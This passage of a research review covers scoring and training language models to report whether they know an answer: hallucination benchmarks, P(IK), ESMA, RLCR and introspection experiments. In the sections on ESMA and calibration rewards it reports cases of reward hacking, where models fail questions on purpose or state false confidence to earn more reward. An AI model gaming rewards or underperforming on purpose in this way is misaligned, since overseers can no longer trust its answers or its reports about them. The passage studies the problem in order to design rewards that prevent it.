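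AA-Omniscience deducts one point for an error, which corresponds to t = 0.5, but it doesn't tell the model so. The choice of penalty decides which model looks best. Here are the scores that Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon would get for the same answers at the thresholds Kalai and colleagues mention:

| Threshold t | Penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | about 59 |
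| 0.5 | 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | about 2 | about 45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | about −130 | about 18 |

Fable might well decline more often if the instructions stated a penalty of 9. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the prompt. Testers could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines when it should, a property the paper calls *behavioral calibration*.

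Since January 2026, Artificial Analysis has included AA-Omniscience in its main index of model capability, where accuracy now counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. Because the two are scored separately, a model that declined every question would still earn the full 5% for hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis also adds an option to decline when it runs the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

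### How far better scoring would help

A developer's own choices matter a great deal to how often a model guesses. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 one of 81%, although the same public benchmarks rewarded guessing by both companies' models. Developers can evidently train a model to decline despite the leaderboards. One could object that the incentive to guess must therefore be weaker than the argument suggests, but this difference doesn't refute the claim that right-or-wrong grading pushes models towards guessing.

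Jackson and colleagues worry that their penalty is harsh enough to make constant refusal look good, and suggest deducting half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. That would lower the confidence a model needs for answering to be worthwhile from 50% to 33%, and a model that answered everything and got half of it right would score 25 instead of 0. No single threshold suits both pub quiz questions and questions about drug doses. Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but argue that stating it at least makes the grading fair.

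Even when a model can search for facts it doesn't know, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

The most important objection for memory is that a threshold can only act on the confidence a model already has. Suppose a model is 90% confident that Obama was born in Chicago. At t = 0.75, its confidence implies an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points for answering, so it answers and loses 3. In LLaMA-3-8B, answer probability separated associated errors like this one from correct answers no better than chance, so raising the threshold would remove correct answers along with the errors. Scoring can discourage a model from guessing when it has some sign that it is guessing. To reduce the other errors, developers would have to improve the confidence itself, for example by training models to report it.

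## Training a model to report whether it knows

One way to make a model's confidence more accurate is to have it answer many questions, check the answers, and train it to predict which ones it gets right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this with Anthropic's early models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained the models to predict the probability of answering a particular question correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know".

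In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", Kadavath et al. had a model with 52 billion parameters answer each question 30 times. If, for example, 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They also added an output that computes P(IK), the estimated probability that the model knows the answer, from its internal state at the end of the question. P(IK) is therefore available before the model writes an answer.

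The researchers first trained P(IK) only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and then on four tasks together. The table shows how well each version separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Neither version was trained on the math word problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
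| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Grade-school math word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration carried over less well. The version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on other tasks and gave nearly all the missing-word questions a low P(IK).

P(IK) also doesn't show whether an answer would come from the model's weights or from the prompt. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, although they had never trained it on prompts with documents. The increase is sensible because P(IK) predicts whether the answer will be right. P(IK) can also be high for a guess, as in an example the researchers credit to Owain Evans. A model that picks a random number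 from 1 to 100 when asked for a composite number will be right about three-quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75 even if it knows nothing about composite numbers.

P(IK) might also measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models that had trained on different text. On questions that only one model got right, that model had the higher average P(IK), at 46% versus 41% when the first was right and 48% versus 41% when the second was. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but not much.

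### Scoring the answer and the report together

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to report in words whether they know an answer. They put each question to the model twice, in separate conversations. One prompt asks for the answer, and the other, the *meta question*, asks whether the model knows the answer and tells it to reply "Yes" only if it is sure. The model can't see its answer when it replies to the meta question, so it can't simply defend what it has already written.

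Their method is called ESMA, for Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment. Ordinary training calculates how each weight should change, whereas ESMA tries out random changes. In each round, the software makes 32 copies of the model and adds a small random number to every weight in each copy. Every copy answers 256 trivia questions and the matching meta questions and receives an average reward. The software rescales the 32 averages so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, and then updates the original model:

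new weights = old weights + α · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F₃₂ε₃₂) / 32.

Here ε₁ is the list of random numbers used to make the first copy, F₁ is that copy's rescaled reward, and α sets the size of the step. A copy that does worse than average has a negative F, so the weights move away from it. Suppose there were only two copies and one weight, with random numbers of +1 and −1 and rescaled rewards of +1 and −1. The update would be α · (1 + 1)/2 = α, a step towards the better copy. Park and colleagues ran 750 rounds.

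The reward depends on both replies:

| Answer | "Do you know?" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 2 |
| Right | No | 1 |
| Wrong | No | 1 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0 |

If a model is rewarded only for agreement between its report and its result, with 1 point for right-and-yes or wrong-and-no and 0 otherwise, it can get full marks by failing every question on purpose and saying that it knows nothing. When Park and colleagues tried this reward on Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, the model answered "I don't know" to every direct question. Smaller training steps prevented this, but accuracy still fell from 43% to 36%.

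The extra point for a right answer removes this incentive. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering and saying "Yes" earns 2p on average, while saying "No" always earns 1. A deliberate mistake followed by "No" also earns 1, so it never beats an honest attempt. The best policy is to say "Yes" when p is above 0.5, the same break-even point as in AA-Omniscience. Below 0.5, a deliberate mistake followed by "No" earns as much as an honest attempt, so the reward doesn't protect the model's ability to answer questions that it gets right, say, 30% of the time.

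### What d′ measures

How often a model's reports match its results can be a misleading measure. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from late 2025, got 92.7% of the trivia questions right, and its reports matched its results 91% of the time. If it had always said "Yes", its reports would have matched 92.7% of the time but given no information about individual questions.

Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology called type-2 d′ ("d-prime"). Type 1 refers to answering the question and type 2 to judging one's own answer. The formula is

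d′ = z(share of "Yes" when right) − z(share of "Yes" when wrong),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1, because 84% of the curve lies below one standard deviation above the mean. The published rates imply that Gemini said "Yes" for 97.0% of the questions it got right and 88.4% of those it got wrong. Its d′ is therefore about 1.88 − 1.20 = 0.68.

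A model that says "Yes" at the same rate for right and wrong answers has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. If confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. A d′ of 1 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76.

### How much ESMA improved the reports

Qwen2.5 3B had the highest d′ after training, at 1.02, up from 0.29. Before training, it answered "Yes" for about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, it did so for 71% and 31%. This is a large improvement, but 30% of its answers were still wrong when it reported that it knew.

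The 3B model had a higher d′ than GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), which had the highest d′ of the three commercial models in the study. All three have since had several successors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude got only 7% of the questions wrong, and a strong model's few errors may be unusually hard for it to recognize. Some of those errors may also be correct answers that the grading failed to match.

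Park and colleagues trained seven open models, which started with a d′ between 0.04 and 0.90 and all finished between 0.88 and 1.02. Those final scores may be close to the limit of what models of this size can judge from the question alone.

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward, also worked fairly well. It raised the 3B model's d′ to 0.87, although Park and colleagues argue that evolution suits the task because standard training can't calculate a gradient across two separate conversations. In the 1.5B model, GRPO reached 0.70, compared with 0.93 for ESMA, and needed more than four times as much computing as ESMA. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from scoring the answer and the report together, with evolution adding some more.

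### Ruling out shortcuts

A model could improve its d′ on TriviaQA by learning, for example, that it is usually right about actors and wrong about battles. Park and colleagues therefore tested the trained models on other questions without any further training. These are the results for Qwen2.5 3B:

| Test | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| FreebaseQA | 0.27 | 1.17 |
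| NQ Open | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| WebQuestions | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Grade-school science | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Questions in Chinese | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Questions in Korean | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Questions in Spanish | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The gains carry over best to other sets of short factual questions in English. They are much smaller for science problems and for two of the three other languages.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) raises the concern that long reinforcement learning on a set of questions is more likely to make a model memorize specific facts than correct its confidence in general. These results also help address that concern. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 36% to 51% on TriviaQA, but it rose by a similar amount on FreebaseQA, from 34% to 50%, so the model probably learned to answer more effectively rather than memorizing the trivia.

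Park and colleagues then replaced the two prompts with a single one that told the model to answer or say "I don't know". For the 3B model, agreement between this choice and the result rose from 60% to 78%, although training had never used this prompt. But this is again raw agreement, without the correction that d′ provides, so part of the rise could come from a change in how often the model declines.

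The last control used the invented events from FictionalQA. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the dataset's questions and answers, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%. They then ran ESMA on ordinary trivia, and the model's d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The model had never trained on meta questions about these events, so it must have applied a general skill to newly learned facts.

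They conclude that the model was checking its knowledge rather than reacting to familiar words. But an accuracy of about 50% after training on half of the questions suggests that the test included both halves. If so, the model had seen the exact wording of most of the questions it got right and few of those it got wrong, so it could have done well just by recognizing familiar questions. A better test would teach the facts through articles and keep all the questions out of training.

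The study doesn't compare the reports with a measure of how famous the subject is, such as Wikipedia page views. A model that learned to say "Yes" about famous subjects could probably reach a respectable d′ on all the English datasets. It would still miss associated errors, which refusal training mostly failed to catch in LLaMA. Park and colleagues don't report separate results for these errors.

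### Rewarding stated confidence

A yes-or-no report is crude, and other researchers have trained models to state a probability instead. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, by default, chat models with three to nine billion weights state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether right or wrong. The paper also reports an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to do better, which produced a negative result on the preregistered test.

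The best-known method is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced. The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses how uncertain the answer is, and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts and other predictions. A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.64. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

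This result depends on the details of the reward. The next table compares an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success to a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

| Reward | Honest attempt, 20% confidence | Deliberate mistake, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 0.04 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | −0.30 | 0 |
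| Minus the Brier score, with nothing for correctness | −0.16 | 0 |

The RLCR reward favors an honest attempt, but under the other three a model does better by failing on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and found that models trained on ordinary datasets learn it for some questions. They also worked out which rewards are safe and connected them to the threshold scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed. If a quiz draws its threshold t at random, favoring low values in proportion to 1 − t, and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence is above t, the model's average score is exactly the RLCR reward.

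Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it. On new questions of this kind, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the *calibration error*, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model they had rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63%. But much of the uncertainty here is about whether the prompt contains the evidence, which a model can judge by reading the prompt.

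Questions from unfamiliar datasets are a harder test. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the experiment and added their own method, in which the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is right, the reward is reduced when the two confidences differ. If it is wrong, the reward is reduced further the higher the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. The first two rows below come from Damani and colleagues and the rest from Lee and Lee, who used a slightly different set of test questions. Both sets mix reasoning problems with questions about facts.

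| Model and training | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, RLCR on HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RLCR on math | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RLCR on math (repeat) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B, RLCR on math | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B, RL-ARC on math | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

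Calibration error falls by a third or more in every row, but AUROC barely changes in most cases after training on math. The models have mainly learned to be less confident overall and are hardly better at telling which answers are wrong.

A developer can get that kind of improvement without training the model. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, a simple statistical correction to a model's stated confidence reduced the calibration error on PopQA from 0.62 to 0.03. When Park and colleagues applied an existing method for training calibration to Qwen2.5 3B, the calibration error fell from 73% to 2%, but d′ rose only from 0.29 to 0.41.

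Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar questions often remains high. They also found that when their model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

### Being right and being exact

P(IK), ESMA and RLCR all train a model to predict whether its answer is right. None of them trains it to say whether its wording is exact, and the two can differ. If a model works out by counting that Hart's article is in volume 56, ESMA gives it the full 2 points for saying that it knows, just as if it had stored the number. If it recites a misprinted reference word for word, ESMA rewards it for saying that it doesn't know.

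No published study appears to train a model to report whether its wording is exact. The closest work trains models to name a source. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) teaches a model to link what it learns to an identifier for the source document. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds identifiers to documents during continued training, then teaches the model to cite them in its answers without looking anything up. *DebugLM* (2026) attaches tags to whole sets of training data so that the model can report which set a behavior came from. It is unclear whether such tags would still work with millions of overlapping sources.

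A correct citation shows where a fact came from, but the sentence it supports may still be a paraphrase. *ParaPO* (2025) deals with exact wording, but it trains models to reproduce less of their training text, not to report when they are reproducing it.

### A proposal for training on provenance labels

The missing labels could come from a model whose training data is public, such as Pythia. Nobody seems to have tested this proposal.

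The basic procedure would be to ask the model for many passages, compare each with the training documents, and label it as exact or not. The model would then learn to state a confidence q that its wording is exact. The reward could be −(q − E)², where E is 1 for an exact passage and 0 otherwise. Using this Brier score alone would normally encourage deliberate mistakes, so the model should write all the passages before this training starts, so that it can't improve its score by misquoting. Adding a point for exact passages, as RLCR does for right answers, would also prevent deliberate mistakes, but it would push the model to memorize more text, including copyrighted text.

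The hardest part is stopping the model from learning a rule about kinds of text, such as "Bible verses are exact and news articles aren't". It could also learn to recognize text that many websites copy. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more text with larger model sizes, more copies in the training data, and longer prompts. A rule based on how often people quote a text would therefore often be right, even though it ignores what this particular model has stored. Because model size and prompt length also matter, each training label would apply only to the model and prompt used to produce it.

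Invented documents can avoid this problem because researchers can decide at random what the model sees. Suppose they have several articles about each of 300 fictional events, similar to those in FictionalQA. They hold back one article for each event in the second and third groups below. For every event, they prompt the model for one particular article with its headline and opening words.

| Events | What the model trains on | What it should produce | Correct report |
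|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | The requested article, many times | The exact text | The wording is exact |
| 100 | Many other articles about the event, each worded differently | Correct facts in different words | The facts are familiar, but the wording isn't exact |
| 100 | Nothing about the event | An invention | Neither |

Because events are assigned to groups at random, a classifier that saw only the prompts would have an AUROC of about 0.5, and anything the model achieved beyond that would have to come from what it had learned in training. The second group is the most important because a model that only detects familiar subjects would report remembering the exact wording of those events too, just as a person with a good gist memory may accept a paraphrase as the original. The researchers would train the report on some of the events in each group and test it on the rest.

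This would also make the labels more reliable. A match with the training data doesn't always show that the model stored the text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes models exactly completing strings that researchers had removed from the training data. But when Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested models on invented articles kept out of training, the models almost never completed the endings exactly, at any stage of training, so an exact match on articles like these is good evidence that the model stored the text.

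Researchers would still need to test the model on real texts to find out whether the skill carries over to statutes, poems and references. They could compare the model's reports with a simple predictor based on the type of text, its number of copies and the length of the prompt. The labels should also cover short stretches rather than whole passages, because a model may recite most of a law exactly but reconstruct a single word.

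## Whether a model's report about its memory reflects its internal state

When a model reports that it remembers a passage exactly, it may be basing that report on the question rather than on what happened during recall. Suppose a user asks for 100 passages, half from famous texts and half from obscure ones, and the model gets 45 of the famous passages and 5 of the obscure ones exactly right. If it claims to remember every famous passage exactly and no obscure one, 90 of its 100 reports are correct, and their AUROC is 0.90. But anyone with a list of famous texts could have made the same reports, and they don't help find the five famous passages that the model misquoted.

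Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on its internal state by changing that state without changing the prompt.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a method called *concept injection*. To get a vector for a word such as "poetry", Lindsey recorded the model's hidden state after a request to talk about poetry and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. The test prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the hidden states at one layer while the model read the question and responded.

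A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and identified the concept, and did so before writing the word itself. Otherwise, the model could have inferred the injection from its own odd output. Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model in 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models made no false reports.

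Injecting the same vectors didn't produce more yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, which suggests that the injections didn't simply make it more likely to say yes. Random vectors had to be about four times as strong before the model detected any of them, and it then detected only 9 in 100.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on memory. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's response. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the vector after the response had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore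 depended partly on its earlier internal state, but any claim to have meant the word was false, since Lindsey had chosen it.

Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail these tests, that the mechanism may be shallow and specialized, and that injection puts a model in a state unlike any in normal use. Lindsey also notes that a model can judge its own knowledge without introspecting, for example when Claude's known-entity features respond to a familiar name.

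### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that experiments like these don't yet establish that models introspect. One of their two conditions for introspection is privileged access, which for a model means that nobody could reproduce its report from the input alone. The reports about famous texts fail this condition.

The other is *second-order computation*. The model has to form a representation of its own processing, such as "I produced this answer by guessing", and base its report on that representation. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state is longer than some threshold. The rule responds to the model's internal state and might detect injections reliably, but it only reacts to length and doesn't represent the state as altered.

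Concept injection provides privileged access by design, since the prompt is the same with and without the injected vector. Second-order computation is much harder to establish because a simple trigger and a real monitor can produce the same report. Singh and colleagues acknowledge having no direct test for it.

### Predicting whether memory or the prompt will dominate

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most closely related to memory in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave models questions with a false answer in the prompt. For example, one prompt said that according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital of France. They measured how strongly each answer was represented in the model's hidden states while it reasoned, which they call *belief dominance*.

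One method inserts each hidden state into a separate, neutral prompt that asks the model to describe it, then checks which answer the description mentions. An answer's dominance score is the fraction of hidden states whose descriptions mention it. If 16 of 40 descriptions mention "Paris" and 6 mention "New York", the scores are 0.40 and 0.15.

The researchers sorted the scores into low, medium and high. They showed the model 30 questions with these labels, without explaining what the labels meant, and had it predict the labels for other questions. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 70B did better than chance on these factual questions, which the researchers took as preliminary evidence that models can monitor their own beliefs.

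Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the same labels. Each classifier received only the vectors that a model assigns to two names, such as France and New York, before its layers process them. The table shows accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each label, where chance is 33%.

| Predictor | Llama: stored answer | Llama: prompt's answer | Gemma: stored answer | Gemma: prompt's answer |
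|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Classifier given the subject and the prompt's answer | 49% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| Classifier given the stored answer and the prompt's answer | 50% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

The models did no better than the classifiers in any column, so their success doesn't demonstrate privileged access. The comparison shows that the names contain enough information to explain how well the models did, but it doesn't prove that the models relied on the names. It is also uneven, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30.

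Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tried to rule out that the model calculates the label from the names in the question. They injected a hidden state that represented the prompt's answer. The question stayed the same, but Gemma's predictions of high dominance for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. Singh and colleagues reply that the injection also disturbs the model's representation of the names, so a model that calculated the label from them would change its prediction too. Their objection seems right. A more convincing intervention would change an answer's dominance without changing how the model represents the names.

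Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers picked up how common each name is. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give some support for this. They tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted stored facts, and the models generally kept to the stored answer more often for common names. But the effect disappeared in two larger Qwen3 models, and rewording the question could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. Name frequency can therefore be only part of the explanation.

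A better way to establish privileged access is to randomly assign what the model has to report. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 invented people, whose preferences the researchers had drawn at random. The training data included only the choices that followed from those preferences. The model's later reports of how much each feature mattered correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices, and at 0.74 after training on accurate reports. The original GPT-4o had no information about the random preferences, and its guesses showed almost no correlation. Even so, the trained model may have been retrieving a stored fact about its preferences rather than observing a decision.

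### An altered state or an odd prompt?

In Lindsey's main experiment, a model that detects only that something is unusual would give the same yes-or-no answers as one that detects an injection. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third condition, "gaslight". In it, they open the prompt by insisting that the model is obsessed with a concept and can't stop thinking about it, but they don't alter its hidden states.

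When the only choices were "injected" and "not injected", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. They also reported injections in the gaslight trials. Here is how often the other three models reported an injection:

| Model | Nothing changed | Vector injected | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
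| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often for the gaslight prompt as for a real injection. This is somewhat reasonable, because a model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi has only two answers to choose from, and the other one describes its situation no better.

The fairer test added "prompt manipulation" as a third choice. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 29% of the real injections as injections and 30% as prompt manipulation. Llama 3.1 70B was near chance, Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma failed too. These four models confused the two kinds of interference. The fifth, Qwen2.5 72B, had shown no sign of detecting injections.

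With a differently worded prompt, Llama 3.1 70B partly distinguished the two cases, reporting an injection in 40% of the injection trials and 17% of the gaslight trials. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the two-choice test isn't evidence of introspection. They don't claim that models lack the ability to separate the two cases, and they think training could probably teach it.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, argue that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection rather than an alternative to it, if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on text the model has already written, and isn't just the injected concept put into words. In their test, the prompt contained ten marked tokens, and the researchers injected a vector at one of them or at none. Three small open models picked the right token in 44% to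 66% of trials with an injection, where chance is 10%. A general sense that something is unusual wouldn't be enough to locate the injection. Random vectors of the same size didn't have this effect. Different attention heads influenced whether a model reported a change and where it said the change was.

These figures probably overstate how well the models perform, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. The Llama model also wrongly reported a change in 37% of the trials where there was none. But the result shows that some reports contain specific information about the model's internal state.

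Neither side has shown that ordinary recall produces a signal that reaches a model's report. Models may fail to report an internal state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state associated with pain that changed a model's behavior and that a probe could still detect where the answer formed. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training, it almost never reported the state more often than in matched controls. Models may also report a state but name the wrong source. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that process both images and text often reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture.

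### Reporting where an answer came from

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about models' reports on ordinary answers. The study gave four open models a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. For example, when asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document states this or is about Canada. It names the document as its source in the first case and its own knowledge in the second.

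As a model reads and writes, it stores numbers for each token, called *keys* and *values*, that it can use when processing later tokens. The researchers edited these numbers after the model had answered but before they asked about the answer's source. Replacing the document's numbers never changed the model's report, even though the model could quote the new document when asked. But when they copied the numbers for the question and answer from a run with a different document, leaving the text of the document, question and answer unchanged, the report switched to match that run every time.

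The models' reports therefore depended on a trace left over from answering, not on rereading the document or judging the answer by its wording. When the researchers also adjusted this trace in the two smaller models while they were answering, the answer itself switched between the document's version and the stored one in 51% to 85% of cases.

The study can't establish how reliable these reports are, because the researchers used only runs in which the model had given the expected answer and the expected report. They also acknowledge that the trace may record that the document contained the answer, rather than that the model used it. A model that already knows the capital of France may not need the document, but it still reports the document as its source. Although the reports depend on the model's internal state, a person who checked whether the document contained the answer could have predicted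 every report in the unedited runs, and so would have learned nothing new from them. The experiment also treats everything from the weights as "knowledge", so a recited sentence and a reconstructed one would get the same label.

Word-pair experiments by Ranjan and colleagues showed that models' reports about sources become less reliable when other material comes in between. After a block of 10 or 20 pairs, models that received no feedback correctly identified the source of 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, an average of 57%, because they tended to attribute everything to the user. When the researchers told the models after each judgment whether it was right, both figures were about 57%. The feedback removed the bias overall but didn't make the models better at telling the two sources apart.

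The averages hide large differences between models. One version of Gemma 3 27B got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations without feedback. Llama 3.3 70B had a d′ of 2.0 with 10 pairs, which corresponds to about 84% accuracy for a model with no bias, and 1.6 with 20 pairs. Feedback raised its d′ with 10 pairs to 2.3 but made its confidence misleading, because a correct judgment had higher confidence than an incorrect one only about a third of the time.

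The layout of the conversation affected Gemma 3 12B's results even when the test came immediately. When the model had to do everything in one message, it miscopied 63% of the user's words but always correctly identified the source of the words it copied correctly. Spreading the steps over several messages reduced copying errors to 10%, but also reduced the model's accuracy about the source of correctly copied words to 54%. Source reports that work in a short test may therefore fail in a long conversation.

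### When a familiar problem inflates confidence

Memorization may also distort what a model reports about its abilities. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models write difficult problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that each model rated as feasible for itself. They kept the problems that the model confirmed as feasible in a second check, then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions, changed the numbers by about 15%, and asked again.

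GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 judged 79% of the altered problems infeasible, compared with 58% for Mistral Large and 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had mistaken their memorization of problems for an ability to reason. This would be the reverse of the recall failures in WikiProfile, where models had stored more than they could produce.

The experiment shows that the judgments are unstable, but it provides little evidence that memorization is the reason. The researchers never checked whether the original problems appeared in the training data. They also selected problems that a model had just called feasible, so random variation in its judgments could only lower the share judged feasible. Running the unaltered problems through the final test would have shown how much of the drop came from this variation. The researchers inspected only 10% of the samples by hand,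 so some alterations may also have made problems inconsistent.

The published scores are also inconsistent with each other. A second score gives the share of pairs, among a problem and its three altered versions, that received different verdicts. By the paper's definitions, this score must be at least half of the first, but for Mistral Large's science problems the paper reports 0.96 for the first score and 0.34 for the second.

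### What a report can do without introspection

A model's report about its memory arguably doesn't have to be introspective to be useful, because a user can act on it if it predicts errors. ESMA, the training method of Park and colleagues, made models' reports better at predicting wrong answers, but this result doesn't establish whether the reports were introspective.

This is a good reply when the aim is to decide which answers to check. With the 100 passages above, a developer could have the model look up every text that it doesn't claim to remember. That would catch 45 of the 50 misquotations and add five unnecessary searches. It doesn't matter for this purpose that the model is only recognizing famous titles. However, a list of famous titles would be just as useful, and the reports may stop working when users ask for different kinds of text.

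The reply doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular quotation is exact. The model gives the same report for the five famous passages it misquotes as for the 45 it quotes correctly, and readers are least likely to suspect those five errors. The reply also fails for questions about provenance. A report based on a novel's fame can't establish whether the model copied a particular paragraph from the novel or composed it, even if such reports are usually right about novels.

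Those uses require privileged access but not second-order computation. A crude trigger would be enough if it fired when the model recited stored text and not when it filled a gap, even if nothing in the model represented the difference as a fact about itself. Singh and colleagues suggest testing a proposed monitor on cases where either the thing it should detect or the cue that might set it off is present without the other. For exact recall, those cases are famous passages that the model hasn't stored and obscure ones that it has.

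## Quoting laws, scripture and references from memory

In laws, scripture and bibliographic references, one changed word or digit is an error. People who check a model's citations often combine three tests: whether the cited item exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the quoted wording is exact. A citation can pass the first test and fail either of the others.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) collects failures of each kind from US court filings. One party cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that doesn't exist. A lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision for a point about defamation that it never discusses. In a third filing, the plaintiff cited *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision, with a quotation that isn't in it. *Chambers* does concern a court's inherent power to punish bad faith, so the invented quotation had the gist right.

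Existence is the easiest of the three to test because software can look up each item in a database, and large studies often test only that.

### Thai statutes

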